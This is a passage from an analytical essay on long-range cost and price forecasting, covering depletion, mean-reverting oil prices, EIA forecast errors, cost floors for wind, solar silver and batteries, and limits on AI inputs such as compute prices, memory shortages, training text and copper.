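Owners would also need to know how much of the resource exists, where it is and what its price will be decades from now. Mercure and Salas (2012), in *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources*, consider this unrealistic and instead use a cost-supply curve to calculate the long-run price from the cost of the most expensive production needed to meet demand. Their example is the Canadian tar sands, where activity surged when oil passed $85 to $95 a barrel in 2007, stopped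 when the price dropped in 2008 and resumed in 2009. The method gives a floor for the long-run price but does not forecast booms and slumps. The floor can also change, as Rystad Energy later estimated a break-even price of $57 for oil sands.

Livernois concludes that rent may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far, but that the price record does not contradict the Hotelling rule, because so many other forces affect prices. This gives forecasters a reason to leave a rising rent out of the main projection. It still makes sense to include one in a separate case if a stock is well measured, has no cheap substitute and will run short within a few decades.

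### Prices that return to an average

A statistical alternative leaves out rent and assumes that the price wanders but is slowly pulled back towards a long-run average. Way and colleagues use such a model for oil, coal and gas:

log price this year = log price last year + b × (log average − log price last year) + shock

Here *b* is the share of the gap that closes each year. If *b* is zero, the price follows a random walk without drift.

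The table compares the forecasts, with 95 percent ranges in brackets, for an oil price starting at $96 a barrel, about the expected average for Brent crude in 2026. The other values are illustrative: the long-run average is $60, *b* is 0.2 and a typical yearly shock is 25 percent.

| Years ahead | Random walk | Return to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 ($59 to $157) | $87 ($54 to $143) |
| 10 | $96 ($20 to $452) | $63 ($28 to $142) |
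| 30 | $96 ($7 to $1,405) | $60 ($27 to $136) |

The random walk's range keeps widening, and by year 30 it includes prices high enough to end most uses of oil. The other range hardly changes after the first decade, because old shocks fade as new ones arrive. Way and colleagues give a similar range for 2050, $20 to $110 a barrel.

Wright's law is used to forecast the cost of solar because that cost has fallen steadily as production has grown. Fossil fuel prices are about where they were 140 years ago despite enormous growth in production, so experience has had no net effect on them. Wright's law would therefore give a nearly flat forecast for oil, but it would treat every price shock as permanent.

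#### The objection that this also extends a trend

Projecting a constant average price is also trend extrapolation, with a trend of zero. It therefore depends on technology continuing to offset depletion, which Tilton warns is not guaranteed.

Assuming a level real price also means assuming that mining productivity grows as fast as productivity in other industries. In the Gulf of Mexico, net productivity growth was 0.2 percent a year, below the national average of 0.7 percent that Livernois cites, so discoveries or other savings would have had to make up the difference to keep the real price level.

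Way and colleagues also use the same fossil fuel prices in every scenario, whether the world phases out these fuels by about 2050 or keeps burning them. Depletion should be worse if the world keeps burning them. Accounting for this would make fossil fuels more expensive and strengthen their conclusion that a fast switch to clean energy saves money. That conclusion would be weaker if falling demand made oil cheap.

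The assumption matters more over longer horizons. If technology fell behind by 1 percentage point a year, the average oil price would rise from $60 to $81 in 30 years, still well within the range of $27 to $136. Over a century it would rise to $162, above the range.

A forecaster can allow for this by treating the trend as uncertain. If the trend has a standard deviation of *s* a year, this uncertainty adds (sτ)² to the variance of the forecast *τ* years ahead. With *s* at 1 percentage point, the range widens to $22–$164 after 30 years and $7–$500 after 100. The forecaster has to choose *s* by judgement, since no price record shows how often a long balance between technology and depletion breaks down. But leaving *s* out means assuming that the balance will never change.

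### The accuracy of official price forecasts

The EIA has published long-range energy projections for decades and compares them with what happened. Its latest review, the *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), finds that real gas and coal prices have generally been lower than projected, while electricity prices have been close to or slightly below projections. Shale drilling improved faster than expected, which made gas cheaper and reduced demand for coal.

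EIA's review of its past projections no longer focuses on percentage errors, so the latest full set is in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers projections published since 1994 and outcomes up to 2021. The average error in projected prices was 45.6 percent of the actual price for crude oil, 46.9 percent for natural gas, 20.5 percent for coal and 9.8 percent for electricity. The average error for total energy consumption was 9.2 percent. Oil price projections have not been improving, since an earlier edition put their average error at 41.5 percent for outcomes up to 2017.

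The agency's projections assume existing laws and are not strict forecasts, and the oil price is an input to its model. But many people use them as forecasts, and the oil figures show how closely expectations follow the current price. The 1998 edition projected that oil would cost about $18 to $22 a barrel, in 1996 dollars, until 2020. That was 71.5 percent too low for 2008 but only 7 percent too low for 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand. The 2013 edition, written when oil cost about $100, projected $94 for 2016, but refiners paid $39 for imported crude that year.

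Two-thirds of the oil projections were too low, but raising the next one to compensate would probably not help. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of correction on 18 quantities in the agency's outlooks and found that it made most forecasts worse. Assuming no change was more accurate than the official projection for 10 of the 18, although demand was flat during the test period, which favoured this method.

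### How wide a range to state

The agency's high and low scenarios are a poor guide to uncertainty. Kaack and colleagues found that, on average, only 14 percent of actual values fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. Ranges calculated from the errors of past projections did significantly better.

For prices, the method measures each past error as the logarithm of the ratio of the projected price to the actual price. The forecaster calculates the standard deviation *s* of these errors for each horizon, then divides and multiplies the new forecast by e^(1.28s) to get the low and high ends of an 80 percent range. The table gives this factor for the four prices, using the standard deviations in EIA's 2022 review.

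| Price | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Coal | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Electricity | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A forecast of $70 for oil in ten years therefore has an 80 percent range of about $25 to $197. For a 95 percent range, the multiplier in the exponent is 1.96 instead of 1.28, which gives $14 to $341.

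This is much wider than Way and colleagues' range for 2050, despite the shorter horizon. Most of the errors in the official projections come from one long climb in the oil price and the fall that followed, both of which were missed by projections that stayed close to the current price. A forecast that starts from a long-run average might do better, but it has no comparable published record of errors. Until it does, a factor of about three in each direction is a sensible 80 percent range for the oil price ten or more years ahead.

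The range should not narrow at longer horizons. The standard deviation for oil drops from 0.81 at ten years to 0.52 at 15, but fewer projections extend to 15 years, and many of those were for dates after the price had come back down. Keeping the ten-year factor and adding the allowance for an uncertain trend is safer.

Even short-term price forecasts need a wide range. Brent averaged $69 a barrel in 2025, so a forecast of no change would have had an 80 percent range of about $53 to $90 for 2026. The 2026 average is expected to be $96, which is outside that range, but an 80 percent range should miss about one time in five.

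Most metals have no such record of official projections. Kaack and colleagues' substitute is the price history itself. For a ten-year forecast of the copper price, the forecaster takes every pair of years ten years apart, calculates the change in the logarithm of the price between them, and uses the standard deviation of those changes as *s*. Because the pairs overlap, the resulting range is a rough estimate.

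## Allowing for raw materials and other costs that do not fall

Solar panels contain silver and batteries contain lithium, so depletion can also raise the cost of manufactured goods. The effect depends on the mined material's share of the product's cost. A doubling of the silver price raises the cost of a solar panel by 3 percent if silver accounts for 3 percent of that cost, and by 30 percent if it accounts for 30 percent. This share tends to grow over time, because manufacturers keep reducing their other costs.

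### Adding a constant cost to a falling one

Suppose a product costs $100 to make. Manufacturing accounts for $70 of this and gets 10 percent cheaper each year. The other $30 pays for a material, and neither its price nor the amount used changes. The last column of the table shows what a forecaster would predict by extending the first ten years' trend in total cost.

| Year | Manufacturing | Material | Total | Material's share | Forecast from the first decade |
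|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70.00 | $30 | $100.00 | 30% | |
| 10 | $24.40 | $30 | $54.40 | 55% | |
| 20 | $8.50 | $30 | $38.50 | 78% | $29.60 |
| 30 | $3.00 | $30 | $33.00 | 91% | $16.10 |

The forecast for year 20 is lower than the $30 cost of the material alone. That $30 is a *cost floor*, a level that a product's cost cannot fall below because one of its components does not get cheaper.

The floor is hard to detect from the total cost, which falls by an average of 6.5 percent a year in the first five years and 5.3 percent in the next five. If random shocks typically move the cost by 10 percent a year, the difference between two five-year averages has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so nobody would notice a slowdown of about one point. Recording the two components separately would reveal the floor immediately.

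Depletion makes the outcome worse. If the material's price rose by 2 percent a year, the total cost would fall to about $53 in year 20 and then rise, even though manufacturing kept improving at the same rate.

### Coal-fired electricity

In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and Jessika Trancik divide the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into fuel, construction and operation. Although coal did not get cheaper, the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour fell until about 1970 because power stations needed less coal to produce it. The earliest stations turned less than 3 percent of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average was about a third.

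Construction cost per kilowatt of capacity also fell, by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970, and the total cost of electricity fell by 90 percent. McNerney and his co-authors attribute 55 percent of that decline to better efficiency, 26 percent to running plants for more of the year and only 12 percent to cheaper construction. The cost of electricity therefore fell for about 70 years even though the price of one input stayed flat.

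That way of saving fuel is mostly used up. Average efficiency in the United States has stayed at 32 to 34 percent since the 1960s. Raising it to 43 percent would reduce the fuel cost by 23 percent, and even a plant that wasted no energy, which is impossible, would reduce it by only about two-thirds. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40 percent of the total cost, so if fuel costs stayed the same, coal power could get at most about 60 percent cheaper, even with free construction and operation.

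This projection assumes that plants become cheaper again, which so far has not happened. Coal power became 57 percent more expensive between 1970 and 2006, almost entirely because plants cost more to build. Pollution controls were one reason, but researchers only partly understand the increase. A forecaster in 1970 who correctly predicted that the price of coal would not fall would still have missed the rise in construction costs, the main cause of the next change in the cost of coal power.

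McNerney and his co-authors compare this to the Model T Ford, which followed Wright's law well until Ford replaced it with better, more expensive cars. A plant with sulphur scrubbers is likewise a different product from one without them, so the old cost trend may not apply to it.

The floor that fuel sets under the cost of electricity also moves up and down. Between 1968 and 1978, the rising price of coal by itself increased the cost of generating electricity by 64 percent. Coal prices typically change by about 8 percent from year to year, which changes the cost of electricity by about 3 percent if fuel is 40 percent of the total, and by more than 6 percent if fuel is 80 percent. As the other components get cheaper, fuel becomes a larger share of the total cost, so the yearly swings become larger relative to that total.

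### Wind power and the cost of installation

The best-measured cost floor in recent work has nothing to do with a mineral. Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 data points on solar and onshore wind costs in more than 60 countries, some of them going back 70 years. They calculate the cost of electricity from its components:

cost per MWh = (construction cost × yearly financing rate + yearly operating cost) / yearly output

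The financing rate is the share of the construction cost that the owner must pay to investors each year. Baumgärtner and Farmer then divide the construction cost into the main equipment (the solar module or wind turbine) and the *balance of system*, which covers everything else needed to build the plant, including other equipment, labour, land, permits and the grid connection.

| | Solar | Onshore wind |
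|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | Falls 12% a year | Falls 4% a year |
| Balance of system | Falls 12% a year | Flat for almost three decades |
| Fall in balance-of-system cost per doubling of capacity | 19% to 22% | About 2%, not clearly different from zero |
| Median forecast for 2050 | $8 per MWh | $43 per MWh |
| Cost floor | None found | About $35 per MWh |

The wind floor comes from assuming that balance-of-system costs will stay around $450 per kilowatt. In 2022, wind farms in the countries Baumgärtner and Farmer studied cost an average of $1,440 per kilowatt to build, and their electricity cost $112 per MWh. Baumgärtner and Farmer treat operating cost as a fixed share of construction cost, so the cost of electricity is proportional to the cost of construction. If construction cost fell from $1,440 to $450 per kilowatt, the cost of electricity would therefore fall from $112 to $35 per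 MWh.

By 2050, only $8 of the forecast $43 would be above the floor. If turbines kept getting cheaper by 4 percent a year, that $8 would take another 17 years to halve.

Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that the growth in turbine size has kept installation from becoming cheaper. A larger turbine on a taller tower produces cheaper electricity but is harder to put up, and the added difficulty cancels out what installers have learned. Solar panels, by contrast, have stayed about the same size. If they are right, the two wind trends are connected, and a forecaster should not expect both to continue once turbines stop growing.

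Wind developers might also be using up the windiest sites, which would be a form of depletion. If so, new wind farms should produce less electricity per kilowatt of capacity than older ones in the same country. Baumgärtner and Farmer find no significant trend in either direction, although taller turbines could be offsetting some decline in site quality.

The $35 floor is much less certain than the flat trend in installation costs. Balance-of-system costs vary between countries with a standard deviation of about $400 per kilowatt, nearly as large as the $450 used to calculate the floor. If these costs fell by 1 percent a year from now on, wind power would cost about $36 in 2050 instead of $43. The floor is also a global average, so a country with strong winds and cheap finance could get below it.

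Forecasting the components separately does not always improve accuracy. Baumgärtner and Farmer simulated thousands of artificial cost records and used each to forecast 15 years ahead. When both components fell at the same rate, a single trend in the total did about as well as two separate trends, and slightly better if the record was short. When one component was flat, separate forecasts were more accurate even with little data. These results support dividing up the cost of wind power, but doing so makes little difference for solar. The simulation cannot show whether a component that has been flat will stay flat.

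### The dispute over assumed floors

Energy models have set floors on solar costs, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them. Way and colleagues looked for evidence behind these floors and found none that they considered solid. Newer versions of the models had lower floors, usually with little explanation of how the modellers chose them. In many of these models the cost approaches the floor gradually, so a floor that is too high slows the projected decline years before the cost reaches it.

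Modellers sometimes defend cost floors by saying that learning slows as a technology matures. Way and colleagues found no obvious sign of this in a database of more than 100 technologies. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a slowdown can go unnoticed in total costs for a decade, as in the $100 example. But the modellers still have no positive evidence for the floors they chose.

Way and colleagues accept some floors. They regard a separate fuel cost for coal power as defensible, and they think biofuels may have a floor too, since farmers will grow food instead if energy crops pay too little. They object to floors under components such as the power electronics in a solar plant, which have also been getting cheaper. Farmer co-wrote both this paper and the later one on wind. The earlier paper forecast wind power from a single trend with no floor, and the floor appeared once Baumgärtner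 and Farmer had separate data on installation.

Battery researchers usually calculate floors from mineral prices. Yao, Benson and Chueh (2024), in *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?*, do this for each material in a battery cell:

material cost per kWh = kilograms per kWh × (mineral cost per kilogram + processing cost per kilogram)

The mineral cost follows market prices, while the processing cost falls with cumulative production. As engineers improve the cell, it also needs fewer kilograms of mineral per kWh, down to a practical limit. With lithium at just under $22,000 a ton, the calculation gives a 2030 price of $51 per kWh for lithium iron phosphate cells, a common low-cost type. With lithium at about $10,500 a ton, roughly half as much, the cell price is $45 per kWh, only 12 percent lower.

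Yao and colleagues also explain why lithium-ion cells got cheaper faster than their materials did. Earlier studies put the overall learning rate for cells at about 21 percent, but every material Yao and colleagues examined had a lower rate. Cells got cheaper faster because each new design used less material to store the same energy. A cost floor calculated from the materials in an early cell would have been far too high.

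Changing a battery's chemistry can remove a mineral from the cost forecast. A 2019 study by Hsieh and colleagues forecast that battery packs containing nickel, manganese and cobalt would still cost about $124 per kWh in 2030, mainly because of the prices of cobalt, nickel and lithium. Lithium iron phosphate cells contain no nickel or cobalt, so the prices of those metals do not affect their cost. Sodium-ion cells also replace the lithium with sodium. After the lithium price jumped, manufacturers announced plans for more than 240 gigawatt-hours of sodium-ion cell production by 2030.

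The same jump in mineral prices raised the average price of lithium-ion cells in 2022, for the first time. Cell prices fell again once mineral prices dropped. A forecaster who used 2022 mineral prices to set the floor would have set it too high, because the shortage was temporary.

Mineral floors are still useful in long forecasts. Yao and colleagues show that a learning curve without a floor would bring the cost of lithium iron phosphate cells almost down to the cost of their minerals by 2050, which is hard to believe. Their floor makes much less difference to a forecast for the next few years.

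### The polysilicon shortage

Most solar cells consist largely of polysilicon, which is highly purified silicon. In the mid-2000s, demand from solar manufacturers outgrew the capacity of the plants that purify it. The price rose from roughly $30 a kilogram early in the decade to more than $400 on the spot market in 2008. McNerney et al. note that expensive silicon had already pushed up the cost of solar cells in 2005 and 2006.

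Silicon comes from quartz, which is abundant, and most of the cost of polysilicon comes from processing. Companies built more purification plants, and the spot price was below $100 a kilogram by the end of 2009. Solar costs then fell steeply through the 2010s. A forecaster working during the shortage could have mistaken the high price of silicon for a lasting floor on solar costs. An input can be scarce and expensive without being depleted, and a shortage of factories usually ends within a few years.

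### Silver in solar panels

Silver is a harder case, because it has to come from mines or recycling. Manufacturers print thin lines of silver paste on solar cells to carry the current. According to BloombergNEF figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Silver rally squeezes solar makers struggling with losses* (2026), silver made up 3.4 percent of the cost of a panel in 2023, 14 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in mid-January 2026. By then its price had more than tripled in a year, to over $93 an ounce. Canal Solar's *Silver prices are projected to rise 147% by 2025* reports that the price peaked at $121.64 later that month. The metals-data company SMM gives a lower share for one type of panel, 22.1 percent in 2026, up from 9.9 percent in January 2025.

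The price of silver cannot explain the whole increase. Even if the price had quadrupled, silver's share would have risen from 3.4 percent to only about 12 percent. Most of the rest probably came from other panel costs falling, as in the $100 example, though some newer cells may also use more silver.

If a panel costs 11 cents a watt and silver makes up 29 percent of that, the silver costs about 3 cents a watt, or $32 of the $691 per kilowatt that a complete solar plant cost in 2024. Doubling the silver price would therefore add 29 percent to the cost of the panel but less than 5 percent to the cost of the plant, so silver is a more serious problem for forecasts of panel costs than for forecasts of plant costs.

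A forecaster who looked only at panel prices could also have missed the increase in cost. pv magazine's *Solar module prices lagging behind soaring silver costs* (2026) reports that manufacturers had too much capacity and could not pass the full increase on to their customers.

Solar manufacturers started using less silver when its price reached $50 an ounce in 2011. Over the next three years, according to figures from the precious-metals company Heraeus in pv magazine, the industry's demand for silver fell by about 30 percent while solar installations nearly doubled. That implies that the silver needed for each watt fell by more than 60 percent.

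This time they are also turning to copper, which costs about 0.5 percent as much as silver. Pakistan Today's *Global solar industry accelerates shift from silver to copper as costs soar* (2026) cites an estimate that the switch could save $15 billion a year if factories produce 500 gigawatts of panels. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because it works out to 3 cents a watt, nearly the entire cost of the silver. A researcher quoted by pv magazine expects cells with copper paste to need 2 to 3 milligrams of silver per watt, which would cost 0.6 to 0.9 cents at $93 an ounce. So copper would lower the silver floor by roughly three-quarters but not remove it.

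Replacing silver with copper may also take a while. Copper conducts electricity less well and is difficult to use in the most common cell designs, and SMM reports that most newly installed panels still contain pure silver paste. Heraeus warns that further savings will be harder because manufacturers have already made the easy ones. The reduction after 2011 shows that a floor can fall quickly, but projecting another 60 percent reduction every three years would be a mistake.

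### Finding the component that will dominate

The component with the largest share today is not necessarily the one that will matter most later. Suppose one component costs *A* now and falls at a yearly rate *a*, while another costs *B* and falls at a slower rate *b*, with both rates measured as changes in the logarithm. If *A* is larger than *B*, the two will cost the same after

years = ln(A/B) / (a − b)

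In the $100 example, the material costs more than manufacturing after 8 years. If the silver in a solar plant stayed at $32 per kilowatt and the other $659 fell by 12 percent a year, silver would cost more than everything else combined after about 24 years. With copper paste and only $7.50 of silver per kilowatt, this would take 35 years. Replacing only part of a material can therefore delay this point by more than a decade.

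The learning rate for installation is often the hardest number to find. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, forecast the cost of electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Construction and supporting equipment make up most of the cost of an electrolyser project, and the electrolyser stack makes up the rest. They assume a learning rate of 10 percent for construction and supporting equipment and 20 percent for the stack, partly because solar installation costs have often fallen more slowly than module costs. But Baumgärtner and Farmer find that both costs have fallen equally fast worldwide, while installation has not become cheaper in wind power.

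That choice has a large effect. Under the assumptions of Atouife and Jenkins, if the stack is 40 percent of the cost, five doublings of production reduce a cost of $100 to about $48. If the whole cost has a learning rate of 20 percent, it falls to $33.

A forecaster can allow for costs that do not fall as follows:

1. Divide the latest cost into components that change for different reasons. For each important material, record the price and the amount used separately.
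2. Estimate each component's rate of change from the longest record available. If a component has no record, calculate the forecast with both a slow and a fast rate.
3. Use the formula to find out when the slowest component will overtake the others. If that date is far beyond the end of the forecast, a single trend is probably good enough.
4. If a material will dominate, find out why it is expensive. A lack of processing plants calls for a forecast of new capacity, while worsening deposits call for a forecast of ore grades and extraction costs.
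5. List the ways to use less of the material or replace it, and work out how much would still be needed with each one.
6. Add up the components with the material at its present use and price, then with the best available substitute, and then with the price doubled.
7. Repeat the calculation with data from ten years ago. If the actual cost has since gone below the floor this gives, find out which change in design or price made that possible before setting a new one.

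## Testing AI forecasts for limits of the same kind

Forecasts about AI extend trends in the price of computing, the amount of training text, the supply of electricity and the length of tasks AI models can complete. Depletion can break a trend only if the trend depends on a stock, such as copper ore. A flow, such as the output of a chip factory, limits what people can use this year, but using all of it doesn't reduce next year's output, and companies can build another factory. Any number of factories can use a chip design without using it up, so a design is neither a stock nor a flow.

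### The price of computing

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. The cost of a given amount of computing therefore fell by about a third each year, roughly three times as fast as the price of solar modules.

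Three years is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then rose by a factor of about 2.4 in 18 months as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips took over the market. Extending the early trend of 6 percent a year would have projected a gain of only 9 percent over those 18 months. Compounded over ten years, the range of 36 to 66 percent a year means a dollar would buy 22 to 160 times as much computing, and even that range assumes the trend does not change.

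The series also measures prices, which include the seller's profit. Litowitz and colleagues put the dominant chip vendor's gross margin near 75 percent as of 2024. If competition reduced it to 50 percent, the price would halve with no improvement in manufacturing. That would look like 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate, but margin cuts could not keep halving the price at that rate.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster than the price of computing. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions was falling by a factor of 40 a year. For other scores and tests, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. These figures are based on the price per token (a word fragment that models read or write), so they exclude the extra cost when a newer model writes many more tokens before it answers.

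Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a rougher but more cautious estimate, that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In one example, reaching about 27 percent on a difficult mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by only a factor of three, equivalent to about a factor of five a year.

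Better chips explain only about a fifth of a decline that fast, measured on a log scale. The rest comes from better software and from smaller models that developers train to imitate larger ones. These improvements don't use up a finite resource, but they may still slow down. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size will never be good at general tasks, and that small models trained by imitation do better on tests than in real use. One participant in the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* similarly finds declines of 16 to 26 times a year plausible when measured by test scores, but not as a measure of underlying progress.

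The cost of electricity sets a lower limit on these prices, though that limit can change. By Litowitz and colleagues' figures, a token takes 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, so at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity for a million tokens costs between 0.7 and 14 cents. Microsoft's small Phi 4 model already sold for 12 cents per million tokens in Epoch AI's data. If it uses energy at the bottom of the range, its price could fall by a factor of 17 before it equaled the cost of electricity. At a decline of 5 to 10 times a year, that would take less than two years. Further declines would then require less energy per token or fewer tokens per answer. Physical limits leave plenty of room to reduce energy use, since the theoretical minimum is about 10<sup>19</sup> times lower.

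### The shortage of memory chips

Memory became much more expensive while the price of AI computing was falling. DRAM, the working memory of computers, once cost 20 to 30 cents a gigabit and had reached about $2 by October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue*, 2026), and memory prices rose another 80 to 90 percent in early 2026 (GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026*, 2026).

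This was a shortage of factories, because demand from AI data centres had grown faster than manufacturers could add production lines. Depletion would have raised the cost of making memory, but manufacturers were earning record profits, and TechRadar puts Samsung's operating profit for the third quarter at roughly $80 billion. Output was also still growing, with shipments up about 4 percent from the second quarter to the third, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026).

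New factories take years to build, and the research firm Counterpoint expects most of the large new plants to start production only in 2028 (凤凰网, 2026, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*). SK Hynix, one of the three largest makers, has moved up the schedule for its Yongin site by 12 years and still expects to fall short of demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Yet by July investors were already worrying that the shortage could turn into a glut (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Polysilicon went through the same sequence of shortage, construction and falling prices.

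A random walk would carry this shortage into every later year. A more reasonable forecast keeps the price high until the new plants open and then lets it return towards its earlier trend. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* gives quarterly forecasts that leave prices 19 to 51 percent higher at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reports that the makers expect a long shortage, though they benefit when customers believe this and sign long contracts.

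Even a temporary shortage can make a forecast of computing power wrong. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending grows by 50 percent. For every $100 spent in 2026, $53 would go to processors, buildings and everything else except memory, and in 2027 that amount would be 32 percent of $150, or $48. Spending on everything except memory would shrink by 9 percent. The trend of 49 percent a year cannot show this effect, because its data end in 2025 and leave out the rest of the server.

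### The stock of training text

Of all the inputs to AI, public human writing is the most like a mineral deposit. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated its size in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). They estimated that Google indexes about 250 billion pages and multiplied this by the amount of text on a typical page, which gave roughly 500 trillion tokens. Subtracting low-quality text and allowing for models to be trained on good text several times gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

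If training sets kept growing, developers would train a model on the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032. A short calculation gives similar dates. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Training is most efficient when the amount of text grows with the square root of training compute, the total number of operations used in training. Compute has been growing fivefold a year, so the text needed would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

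| Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Year in which one model would need all of it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2026 |
| 300 | 2028 |
| 1,000 | 2029 |

As with copper, fast growth makes the size of the stock surprisingly unimportant. A tenfold difference moves the date by less than three years.

But a developer who has used all public text can train the next model on the same text again, whereas an exhausted mine produces nothing. Reaching the limit would therefore stop training sets from growing without making them shrink.

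Rereading yields less each time, however. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by training models repeatedly on limited amounts of text. Their fitted formula for a text that a model reads *n* times is

worth in fresh text = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/15.4))

| Times the model reads the text | Worth, as a multiple of one reading |
|---|---|
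| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

A model's fourth reading of a text is worth about four-fifths as much as its first, and its fortieth less than a tenth. This is a kind of depletion, but only for that model, and the text remains intact for the next. The experiments used models small by today's standards, so the exact limit of 16.4 may not hold for large ones. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for rereading, so multiplying it by 16 would count rereading twice.

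The estimate has also grown the way mineral reserves do. In the 2022 first edition of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. By 2024 other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model about as well as books and other curated text, so the usable supply came to include text that had been ruled out as low quality.

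#### The comparison with oil

Ferguson and Levin (2024), in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, argue that people who expect a shortage of data are repeating the mistake of the peak-oil forecasters, whom new extraction methods proved wrong. Like oil, some data are easier to extract than others. Tidy files are easy to use, while badly scanned handwriting and unlabelled video take more work. When AI made little money, companies collected only the cheapest data. Now that better models could be worth a great deal, they have reason to collect more expensive data too.

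Ferguson and Levin list enormous untapped sources of data, which they call "proven reserves". Search engines cannot reach an estimated 96 to 99.8 percent of online data, archives have never scanned most of their paper, and nobody records the hand movements of most surgeons. But many hospital records and company files are off limits by law or by their owners' choice, and much private cloud storage is probably backups and holiday videos. Most of this data is at best a resource, not a reserve, and its total size is as poor a guide to the supply of useful training data as the amount of copper in the earth's crust is to future mining.

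The history of oil supports a narrower version of Ferguson and Levin's argument. Shale kept total oil output growing while conventional output barely grew. They concede that the AI industry is likewise about to run out of cheap data. Their analogy therefore implies that data will become more expensive and that developers will pay for it. OpenAI had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on data licences by 2024.

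#### What developers did next

Developers have since manufactured more training text, which oil companies cannot do with oil. In 2025, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them generated by earlier Qwen models. Microsoft trained Phi 4 largely on synthetic text. In Epoch AI's data, Phi 4 scored 53 percent on the science questions, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, at less than a fiftieth of the price.

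They also turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires problems with checkable answers and a great deal of computing, but little new human writing. The first such models, which reason at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on a combined index of AI ability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

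The approaching limit on text has not slowed AI progress so far. Villalobos and colleagues themselves named synthetic data as a way to continue. The period they gave for full use of public text has only just begun, so their date could still prove right, but it would be a poor estimate of when progress will end.

The substitute also has costs. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning mostly helps by letting models write longer answers, which customers must pay for at every use. From OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimated that it takes 10,000 times more training of this kind to match the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on one axis, and that better training methods can change the result considerably. This is a persuasive objection to the figure of 10,000, but Epoch AI accepts that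 harder tasks need longer answers. In effect, developers have worked around the limited stock of text by using more computing each time a model runs.

### Copper and electricity for data centres

Data centres contain a lot of copper, one of the metals in the Simon–Ehrlich wager. Litowitz and colleagues argue that AI construction may finally create the scarcity that Simon dismissed. Data centres used about 500,000 tons in 2024 and are projected to use 1.1 million tons a year by 2030 and 3 million by 2050. A large new mine takes 15 to 20 years to go from discovery to production.

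Even the 2030 figure is only about 4 percent of world copper demand, so AI would be a minor cause of any shortage. World demand is projected to rise from 28 million tons in 2025 to 42 million by 2040, partly because electric vehicles, power grids and renewable energy will need more copper.

A copper shortage would also do little to stop AI construction. A gigawatt of AI data centre needs 27,000 to 66,000 tons of copper. At an illustrative price of $12,000 a ton, that copper costs $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion, while building and equipping the data centre costs tens of billions. Doubling the copper price would raise the total cost by two or three percent at most, so data centre owners could outbid builders and carmakers, for whom copper is a larger share of costs.

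Litowitz and colleagues cite the mining executive Robert Friedland's claim that 3 percent economic growth will require as much copper in the next two decades as people have mined in the past ten thousand years. If mine output grew by 3 percent a year from today's 23 million tons, it would total about 620 million tons over 20 years. That is about two-thirds of the roughly 900 million tons mined so far and well within current reserves of 980 million tons.

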